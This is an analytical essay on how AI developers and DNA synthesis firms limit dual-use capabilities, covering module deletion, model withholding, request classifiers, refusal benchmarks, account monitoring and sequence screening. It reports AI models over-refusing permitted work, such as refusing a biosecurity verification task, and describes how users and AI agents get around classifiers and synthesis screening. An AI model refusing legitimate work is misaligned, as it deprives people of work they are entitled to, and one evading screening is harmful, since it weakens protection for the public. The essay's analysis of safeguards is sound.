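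The researchers tried this on a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers with four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, which stood in for specialised dual-use code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as never training on it, with no loss of general performance. When the researchers retrained the model on a small amount of malicious data to restore a deleted subject, the GRAM model resisted about as well as one trained on filtered data. An "unlearning" method applied to a finished model only hid the knowledge, and a little retraining restored it.

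They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at each one, and the difference between having a module and not having it grew with model size. This is encouraging, but 5 billion parameters is still small, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone write an exploit. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them, so the worry about programming applies to GRAM too.

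If the method works on large models, it could be used for screening as well as withholding. A company could offer the public a version with all four modules deleted, give a vetted vaccine laboratory one with virology but not cybersecurity, and give a vetted penetration tester one with cybersecurity but not virology. An unvetted user who tricked the public version into ignoring its rules would get little dangerous information, because the model would lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for filtered models that run on a company's own computers. These models can use documents they are given, so the company could give only trusted users access to a library of sensitive material.

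For users without access to the complete model, deleting a module is as imprecise as filtering. It removes the whole subject, including what a nurse or a biology student might ask about. The complete model also still exists, so the company has to guard it.

### Not releasing the model

Nobody has shown how to remove hacking ability from a capable model, so companies have withheld whole models instead. The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In early April 2026, instead of releasing the model to the public, the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to look for flaws in their own code. This is withholding with exceptions, since Anthropic chose the organisations.

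According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), those partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, an average of over 200 each. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries that it said were underrepresented in the first group, including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

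The developer wanted to release the model more widely but said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Over the summer, it began to offer the model's other abilities without its cyber abilities. The public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with dual-use cyber work blocked, except during a brief suspension in June ordered by the US government.

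Wider, indirect access to the cyber abilities themselves began on 21 August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The customer gets a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and a person has to approve each repair. Customers don't interact with the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle, and it planned to bring Mythos-class models into its Cyber Verification Program for vetted professionals.

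This is a clever compromise, because it withholds the model but releases the part of its output that defenders most need. Anthropic argues that the risk is "much lower" than with direct access, which seems right. Some risk remains, because a criminal could use the list of flaws to find places to attack, and could give it to a different model.

Google took similar steps much faster. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) limited a smaller model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners to give defenders a head start. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which offers limited access to Google's most advanced cyber defence tools. On 30 September, the company announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, without releasing it to the public. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new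 AI model over safety concerns*, only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it at first, while the US government got early access and Google gathered feedback from testers.

The restriction lasted 13 days. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), had described the model as "rolling out soon", and Google released it to developers and businesses worldwide on 13 October. A Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described the company as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. The public version has cyber guardrails, and Google expanded Fairwind to hundreds more partners, who get a version without the guardrails. Google had therefore replaced withholding with screening. Thirteen days may be long enough to test a model's guardrails, but very few organisations could have found and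 repaired their own flaws in that time.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

How long a withheld capability stays scarce depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and estimates of that gap vary by method and subject area.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
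| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model | 177 days |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures for how many days open-weight models lag behind closed models in reaching the same scores. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American rule against publishing powerful weights would do little to lengthen the lag, because the leading open-weight model isn't American.

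In its May figures, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind closed models in general. Its estimate for cyber ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier.

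All of these estimates of the lag may be somewhat too short. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. A criminal's target is more like a private test, so the longer figure may be more accurate for real attacks.

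Mythos Preview appeared in April. If Barry's lag applied to it exactly, an open-weight model would have matched it in October or November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Barry's lag is an average, so it doesn't prove that any particular open-weight model has caught up with any particular closed one. But a company that withholds a hacking model should probably plan for others to match it within months.

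I am much less confident in any number for biology, and the cyber figure shouldn't be applied to it without separate evidence. The molecular biologist's one-question comparison described above suggests that the lag may be close to zero for ordinary laboratory advice. For dangerous knowledge, the lag could be longer than for hacking, because developers of open-weight models can filter that knowledge out and still have a model worth publishing, but that depends on how many of them do this.

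### The adaptation buffer

The case for withholding a capability that will soon be public anyway rests on the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before the capability spreads. A new capability usually appears first in one or two expensive models. If the owners give only defenders access to those models, the defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get an equivalent tool. Anthropic describes this as the purpose of Glasswing, which it says gave defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities".

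The argument holds only if four conditions are all met. The lag must be long enough for useful work. Early access must go to people with something to protect, or to those who write their software. They must finish repairing faults in that time, not just find them. And the model must not leak or be stolen in the meantime.

Timing matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that an organisation repairs half of its remaining serious flaws every three months once it has access, and none before then. After t months of access, a fraction 2^(−t/3) of the flaws remains. For each date on which Anthropic widened access, the table gives the share of flaws still open when an equivalent open-weight model arrives.

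| Start of access | Open-weight model arrives after 6 months | Open-weight model arrives after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | 25% | 50% |
| Early June | 40% | 79% |
| Late August | 71% | 100% |

Most of the benefit of a buffer goes to whoever gets access first. With a six-month lag, the first partners fix three quarters of their flaws in time and the August customers fewer than a third. With a three-month lag, the August customers get no head start. The repair rate is made up, but the order of the rows doesn't depend on it.

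The most concrete result of the defenders' early access is the 10,000 flaws they found, but Anthropic's June announcement doesn't give the number fixed. It describes the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the model finds. Many partners had started to use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release, which should keep some flaws from reaching users. Anthropic also released scanning tools to trusted security teams. For open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, it gave $4 million to security organisations and later set up a fund of $35 million in credits for using Claude. Much of this work would probably have happened more slowly without early access. It is harder to say whether it made the world's software much safer by the autumn, because a flaw remains in the software until somebody fixes it.

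A patch protects nobody until people install it, and publishing one can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. A defender has to find the flaw, write the patch and get it onto people's machines, while an attacker with an open-weight model can start from the published patch. If Glasswing's partners publish thousands of patches just as such models become good at turning them into exploits, organisations that update slowly could be worse off for a while.

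Hospitals and utilities are likely to be among the slow ones. They were also poorly represented in Glasswing's first group, so for about two months most of them couldn't use the best available tool on their own networks. Criminals kept working in the meantime, and could use every older model, including open-weight ones, as well as manual methods. Even after the June expansion, only about 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

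I think this is a good objection to how narrow the programme was, but a weaker one to withholding the model at all. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, hospitals and criminals would have got it on the same day. That would have favoured the criminals, because a criminal needs only one working flaw in one hospital, while the hospital has to find all of its serious flaws, get its suppliers to repair them, and install the repairs on equipment that may be in use around the clock. Hospitals also run mostly software made by suppliers, so they benefit when a supplier gets early access, even if they never use the model themselves. Anthropic says that many of the organisations it added in June were such suppliers.

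That defence doesn't cover problems such as a badly configured server or a forgotten password in a particular hospital. A supplier can't find those, but the hospital's own testers could have looked for them in April. The scanning service that Anthropic opened in August gave customers repairs without giving them the model. If something like it had been ready in April, far more defenders could have started earlier at modest risk. So the delay was partly due to a lack of safeguards that nobody had built yet, which will be a weaker excuse for the next model of this kind.

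A buffer helps defenders less in biology than in software. A model that finds a software flaw can often write the repair, and a supplier can send it to millions of machines in a day. New vaccines, stockpiles and better checks on DNA orders generally take longer than the three to ten months estimated above. Delaying a model that could help someone build a dangerous virus might still be worthwhile for the sake of a few months without an attack, but defenders would probably be little better prepared when the delay ended.

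That makes lasting removal more attractive than delay for biology, but removal would achieve little unless it included open-weight models. Filtering takes little extra computation, since the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation for training. The main obstacle is that every leading developer of open-weight models would have to filter their training data, because a single capable model trained on the full data would be enough to undo the others' work.

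## Screening requests to AI models

If a developer can't remove a capability cleanly but doesn't want to withhold the whole model, it can leave the capability in place and check each request as it arrives.

A penetration tester might paste a web server's source code into Claude Fable 5.1 and ask for a working exploit. If a classifier flags the request, Fable doesn't complete it. Anthropic's software instead sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the tester of the switch, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may well block the exploit too. The tester can then reword the request or apply for verified access. Blocked biology questions go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

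The weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the tester switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

Passing a request to a weaker model usually does less harm than refusing it. If the classifier flags a nurse's question about a blood test by mistake, the nurse still gets an answer, but from Opus, the weaker model, instead of Fable. The tester benefits much less from this arrangement if both models refuse to write exploits.

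Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the inside of such a system. Theirs was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes, a probe scores the exchange at almost no cost, using a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. If the score is high enough, a second classifier, itself a small language model, reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

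final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the result passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared roughly 99% of them. Because the more computationally intensive classifier runs on so few exchanges, the whole system needs only 3.5% of the computation of the previous generation of classifiers.

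### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores how suspicious a request looks, and the developer has to choose the score at which the system blocks it. Lowering this threshold catches more misuse but also refuses more legitimate users.

The quantities v and h from the earlier sums give a rule for where to put it. Let p be the chance that a request with a given score is malicious. Answering it does an expected harm of ph and an expected good of (1 − p)v, so the developer should block it when ph is the larger, which means when

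p > v ÷ (v + h)

If one misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as one legitimate answer does good, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious. The developer does this knowing that nearly all requests just above that threshold are innocent. If a weaker model answers the blocked requests, v and h include only the benefit and harm that the stronger model would have added.

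Anthropic calls these blocked but probably innocent requests a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the cybersecurity margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and a classifier it added in June flags additional harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company was even stricter about biology, launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

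A developer can undo some of this by raising the threshold, but that lets more misuse through. Training a classifier to better distinguish the two kinds of request can also help, without necessarily letting more misuse through. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content to block, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. People can now ask Fable to interpret lab results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable usable for professional biology research. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags dangerous content. It gave no figure for the misuse that each version missed, so outsiders can't tell how much more misuse, if any, the new one lets through.

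Narrowing what a classifier blocks also reduces the number of interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after Anthropic's September release. In ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, Anthropic attributes part of the drop to letting Fable 5.1 find software flaws, though not write exploits for them. The change helps testers, but because the drop comes partly from a new policy, it is weaker evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

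### Published error rates

The published refusal rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, mostly because they measure different things.

| System | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025 | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Older design, as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it | Real queries | 0.073% refused |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Real queries to Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | 0.05% flagged |
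| Fable 5, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis's mixed test tasks | About 8% passed to a weaker model |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% refused |

The first row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Anthropic's later classifiers. An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is only about 19 extra refusals. The system also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

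Cunningham and colleagues ran its successor on a month of real traffic in "shadow" mode, recording what it would have blocked. It flagged one query in 2,000 (0.05%), about a third less than the 0.073% that their own version of the older design refused. They also compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which is almost eight times as high. The rest of that drop probably comes from different thresholds and different counting, since the 2025 figure is for conversations and the 2026 figure is for single queries. For several of their experiments, they chose the refusal rate in advance by setting the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. A low refusal rate is therefore easy to achieve, but it is harder to determine how much misuse the classifier still catches at that rate.

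The 0.05% includes both correct and wrongful refusals. Since almost all users are innocent, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that, at least for the sampled traffic.

Nobody can measure detection on real traffic in the same way, because nobody knows how many malicious requests went unnoticed. Cunningham and colleagues instead hired testers to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the two systems were equally strong and the attempts independent, testers would still find at most one weakness in the new system about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and determined users sometimes get past such filters.

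The two Fable figures come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems* and describe the model at launch, before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw most of its fallbacks on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, tried questions from the two fields the classifiers guard and got almost no answers from Fable. Anthropic says in its document on Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

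### Refusals per user

A refusal rate per request doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across users. At 0.05%, someone who sends 5,000 queries a year would expect two or three refusals. But a person who mostly asks for recipes will probably never see one, and a virologist may see them constantly. Suppose 1% of queries come from people who work close to the classifier's subject, and these queries account for all the refusals. Those people would have 5% of their queries refused, so each of them would get 250 refusals in 5,000 queries a year, or about one every working day.

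None of these sources gives a rate per user. The 60% drop per session that Axios reported comes closest, but it applies only to "some users", and a percentage drop is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Refusals also cluster, because a file that triggers the classifier once can do so every time the model reads it. A researcher may therefore lose a whole afternoon to one document.

Screening probably flags legitimate requests from security professionals more often than those from biologists. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the categories in which the company's false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, and the list includes biology but not cybersecurity.

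### BioTIER

Real traffic contains too few dangerous requests to show whether a model refuses the right ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested this directly by giving 52 models a set of 542 biology prompts and counting both kinds of error. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, which fall into three sets:

- 249 concern the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Marshall and colleagues would have models refuse these to all general users.
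- 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse the public but could answer verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless and should always get an answer. Many of them are deliberately close to the line, for example general questions about virology or the history of biological weapons.

Each model received every prompt ten times. Blocks by the developer's filter counted as refusals, so the test covers the model and its filters together. Three smaller AI models voted on whether each remaining reply contained what the user had asked for. An answer counted even if it was wrong or useless.

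Marshall and colleagues repeated the test for four of the models on 2 July. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Model | Refused prompts it should refuse, first run | Same, July | Answered harmless prompts, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 98% or more |
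| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | | About 98% or more |

These scores are for the previous generation of models, because GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out later. They also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models, the scores of three had changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks, under the same model names. GPT-5.5 had stricter refusals than Gemini 3.1 Pro in May but weaker ones by July.

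The strictest models wrongly refuse the most, but the amount of over-refusal that accompanies better screening varies a good deal. Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many dangerous ones and answered at least ten more of every hundred harmless ones, so much of Sonnet's over-refusal added very little protection. Gemini's improvement affected harmless prompts even less, since it refused 28 points more of the dangerous prompts while its score on harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. It still answered about a quarter of the prompts it should have refused, compared with Opus's 5%. For a capability that could contribute to an epidemic, that difference probably matters more than the annoyance to a few hundred students.

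Marshall and colleagues found that the wrongful refusals clustered near the boundary, so Sonnet's 76.3% does not indicate how it treats ordinary biology homework. The other column is harder to interpret because BioTIER counts a refusal of any of the 149 dual-use prompts as correct, on the assumption that an unverified member of the public is asking. The same refusal is wrongful if the person asking is a working virologist. These prompts make up more than a third of those a model should refuse, and a model that refused them all would lock out the scientists who most need the answers.

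All the open-weight models scored in the lower half of the range for refusing dangerous requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, so a malicious person whom Claude turns away can ask DeepSeek-V3.1 instead.

### The limits of content

Better classifiers can reduce mistakes about the content of a request, but they can't determine why someone sent it. If a criminal sends the same words as a penetration tester and falsely claims the same purpose, no threshold can separate the two.

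The content of a request still carries some information. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by an AI security company, gives the example of code that encrypts large parts of a file system in a non-standard way, which suggests ransomware more than privacy. The essay also suggests considering timing, because a script that exploits a flaw published yesterday is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most administrators patched years ago. It recommends more checks on expert-level techniques than on undergraduate material, which anyone can find elsewhere and far more people have a reason to ask about.

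Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 show that the content of a request isn't always enough to decide whether to allow it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. Its classifiers should block all requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as building ransomware. At the other end, Anthropic wants to allow debugging and installing patches. Between these are low-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which Fable often allows, and high-risk tasks, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do these high-risk tasks daily, and that only context separates a legitimate case from a harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It aims to block the high-risk tasks for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

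### Monitoring behaviour over time

A user's history supplies some of the missing context. Suppose each of ten requests is twice as likely to come from a malicious user as from a legitimate one. If the chance that the user is malicious starts at one in a million, a single request raises it to only about two in a million. If the requests are independent, all ten together multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the chance to about one in 1,000. That could justify having a person review the account, but hardly a ban. The method fails when legitimate work produces the same sequence of requests, as a virologist's might.

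User history can also help honest users. Irregular contrasts a newcomer who immediately asks for advanced exploits with a long-standing user who has a record of defensive research. Anthropic is starting to use such trust signals to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

Monitoring requires the company to keep records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to detect abuse spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. Account-level enforcement is already routine. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds, but that total doesn't show how many bans were mistakes (Anthropic, 2026).

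Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in unusual detail what monitoring adds in biology. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians. But they planned to do it at a military research institute, and that combination led Anthropic to investigate further.

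The investigators found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Many were virologists, with ties to both civilian and military institutions. None of this was visible in the blocked request. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities.

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm. If they meant no harm, some of these bans stopped legitimate research, although the users had also broken the company's rules on where people may use Claude.

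In a second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help, which suggests the classifiers reduced the assistance but didn't end it.

The other three cases largely passed the classifiers. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposal was about weakening a virus, which the classifier allows, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with plausible medical uses. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts studying new compounds.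 Anthropic concluded that no classifier can both permit the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, and that only programmes for trusted users can offer the most advanced biology capabilities safely.

The company chose these cases itself and withheld the names and most technical details, so outsiders can't check its judgement of any of them. The conclusion also suits a company that runs such programmes. Still, three cases that its own classifier let through are awkward for it to publish, which makes them more believable.

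Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone with such a connection would have stopped mainly harmless work, so deciding whom to allow is still difficult even when the screener knows more about the user.

The chikungunya case also shows that a ban achieves little if the person can open another account. The platform's operator returned within days under new identities. Within weeks the platform was sending its biology requests to more permissive models, and Claude was again helping to edit the chikungunya research.

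## DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order have faced this problem since before AI chatbots existed, because a vaccine laboratory and somebody who wants to start an epidemic may place orders that look the same. Since the late 2000s, many of these companies have checked both the order and the customer.

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each of which stands for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The company builds the molecule and posts it. Most of this trade serves medicine and ordinary research, but Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, point out that synthetic DNA can also let someone obtain a dangerous virus without starting from a live sample. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence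 and biosecurity*, call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard, because a computer design becomes a physical molecule at this step, whatever software produced the design.

In 2006 the Guardian newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't vetted the purchase properly.

### From order to delivery

When a vaccine researcher orders a gene found in a dangerous virus, the company selling it first checks who the researcher is, usually by comparing the name with watchlists and confirming that the email address belongs to the researcher's university. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent British, American and industry standards agree at least on checking every customer's identity and looking more closely at anyone who orders a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help somebody build a dangerous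 biological agent.

Software then compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. Under the 2024 US rules, companies were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The rules that replaced them in November 2026 lower the minimum length to 50. A short stretch is more likely than a long one to be identical in a pathogen and its harmless relatives, so the new minimum will probably cause more false alarms as well as catch more dangerous orders.

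When the software finds a match, a person reviews it. Some matches mean very little, and the 2024 rules let companies exempt sequences that pose no known risk. If the match is real, the reviewer decides whether the customer has a good reason to want the gene. The reviewer searches for publications and patents, and may ask the customer for proof of a grant award or a biosafety approval. The company then ships the order, refuses it, or reports it to the authorities.

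The sequence check is a form of request screening, and the customer check is a form of applicant screening. The system runs the cheap sequence check on every order and the expensive customer check only on the few that look worrying.

### Flags, minutes and money

The difference in cost is large. Acelas and colleagues cite these figures for orders longer than 200 base pairs (the paired nucleotides of double-stranded DNA):

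| | Sequence check | Customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per order | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Cost per flagged order | £0.53 | £73 |

If companies spent money on customer checks only after the software flagged an order, the costs of £0.95 per order and £73 per flagged order would mean that it flags about 1.3% of orders. The true share is probably lower, because part of the £0.95 presumably pays for basic checks on everyone.

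Nearly all of those flagged orders must come from honest customers, because legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens. If one order in a million were malicious (a rate invented for illustration), there would be about 13,000 flagged orders for each malicious one. Checking all million orders would cost about £1.05 million, which is very cheap if it prevents an epidemic. But the company pays for the checks while the benefit goes to the public, so it is not surprising that cost is a major barrier to wider screening.

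Acelas and colleagues also timed the customer check. Two people experienced in this kind of screening averaged 15.6 minutes and $14.04 per customer. When an AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed it, the check took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18. These costs are far below £73, at least partly because they leave out any later correspondence with the customer and the work of verifying what the customer sends back.

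The researchers dropped several models they had wanted to use, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though the task was itself a biosecurity check.

The share of the market that screens at all is harder to determine. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry group behind the main screening protocol, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Because this figure measures capacity, the remaining 20% could include many small companies. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

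In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a more demanding target for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA security work. They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or machines that make it to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

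### What each check catches

A sequence check flags a known toxin gene whoever places the order, but it doesn't show whether the customer has a good reason for wanting it. A customer check can expose an invented company, a sanctioned institute, or a buyer with no history of relevant work. It is much less useful against an insider, such as a virologist with a real laboratory and publication record who intends harm. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk for this reason.

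The closer customer check normally happens only after the software flags an order, so it usually can't catch dangerous orders the software misses. A flagged order can also get through if the reviewer approves the customer. Suppose the software catches 95% of dangerous orders and the reviewer stops 90% of the malicious customers whose orders it flags. Together they stop 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of dangerous orders, which is lower than either check's individual rate.

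The same arrangement rarely turns away honest customers. If the software flags 1.3% of their orders and the reviewer wrongly rejects a tenth of those, about one honest order in 770 is refused. Applying the full customer check to every order would catch some of what the software misses, but each check takes 15 minutes and costs $14, so no company is likely to do that voluntarily.

### Tests of sequence checks

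Screening software works well on sequences that are already known to be dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a set of sequences to the makers of several screening tools without telling them which were harmful. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool had a detection rate above 95% and classified more than 97% of the sequences correctly. In most disagreements, one tool differed from all the others, often because its makers defined a sequence of concern differently.

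New designs are a bigger problem because screening tools check for resemblance to known threats, and AI protein design tools can produce a sequence that resembles the original much less but may do the same thing. In a study published in Science in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team used AI to generate tens of thousands of versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The weakest tool flagged fewer than a quarter of the versions. After software updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of those that seemed most likely to still work.

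This success is limited. The team didn't make any of the harmful proteins, so "most likely to still work" is a computer's prediction. The remaining 3% also matters more than it would elsewhere, because design software can produce new versions with very little effort. However, someone who got one of those versions past the screening software would still have to test it in a laboratory to know whether it worked.

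The updates may not stay sufficient for long. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a set of tests in which every AI agent did better than the median human expert at evading synthesis screening. Monrad and colleagues, who are trying to spread screening worldwide, accept that many current protocols may be inadequate without further updates. They also say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces.

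*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes judging a sequence by what its protein would do in the body. Working proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints, so a model might learn to recognise a dangerous function even in an unfamiliar sequence. The proposal starts with toxins, the easiest case, and leaves the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease for later. Even if this works, it may only slow the decline in screening's effectiveness. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free automated screening system, predicts that protein design will gradually undermine such checks, although they may first keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years.

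### Tests of companies and customer checks

Good screening software helps only if companies use it and someone follows up on the orders it flags. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the whole process, in an exercise approved by the FBI, by ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. Of these, 36 shipped them. The result shows that a determined buyer could get past nearly all of the companies at the time, including ones that had promised to screen. It doesn't show how companies treat an undisguised request for a dangerous gene, because the researchers had disguised their orders.

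Customer checks also produce errors. Acelas and colleagues gave human and AI screeners 41 profiles based on real researchers, each with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The screeners had to establish whether the person worked at the stated institution, whether the institution was a genuine life-science organisation, whether the email address belonged to the institution, and whether the person or the institution appeared on a sanctions list. Human screeners got 89.0% of these judgements right and the best AI set-up got 90.2%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 41 profiles. If errors on the four questions were independent, a screener with 90% accuracy would get all four right for only about two in three customers.

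The test was also easy in some respects, because every profile belonged to someone with a patent, a publication or some other public trace. Students, laboratory technicians and new companies that keep their work quiet may have none. Such customers face longer reviews, and Acelas and colleagues expect researchers in poorer countries to be among the worst affected. Screeners were also supposed to flag personal email addresses, but they often let them pass when an otherwise reputable Chinese researcher used one. For Chinese customers, 15% of the AI set-ups' checks on email addresses ended in a missed flag, compared with under 5% for other regions. Applying the rule strictly would reduce these errors but inconvenience more honest scientists.

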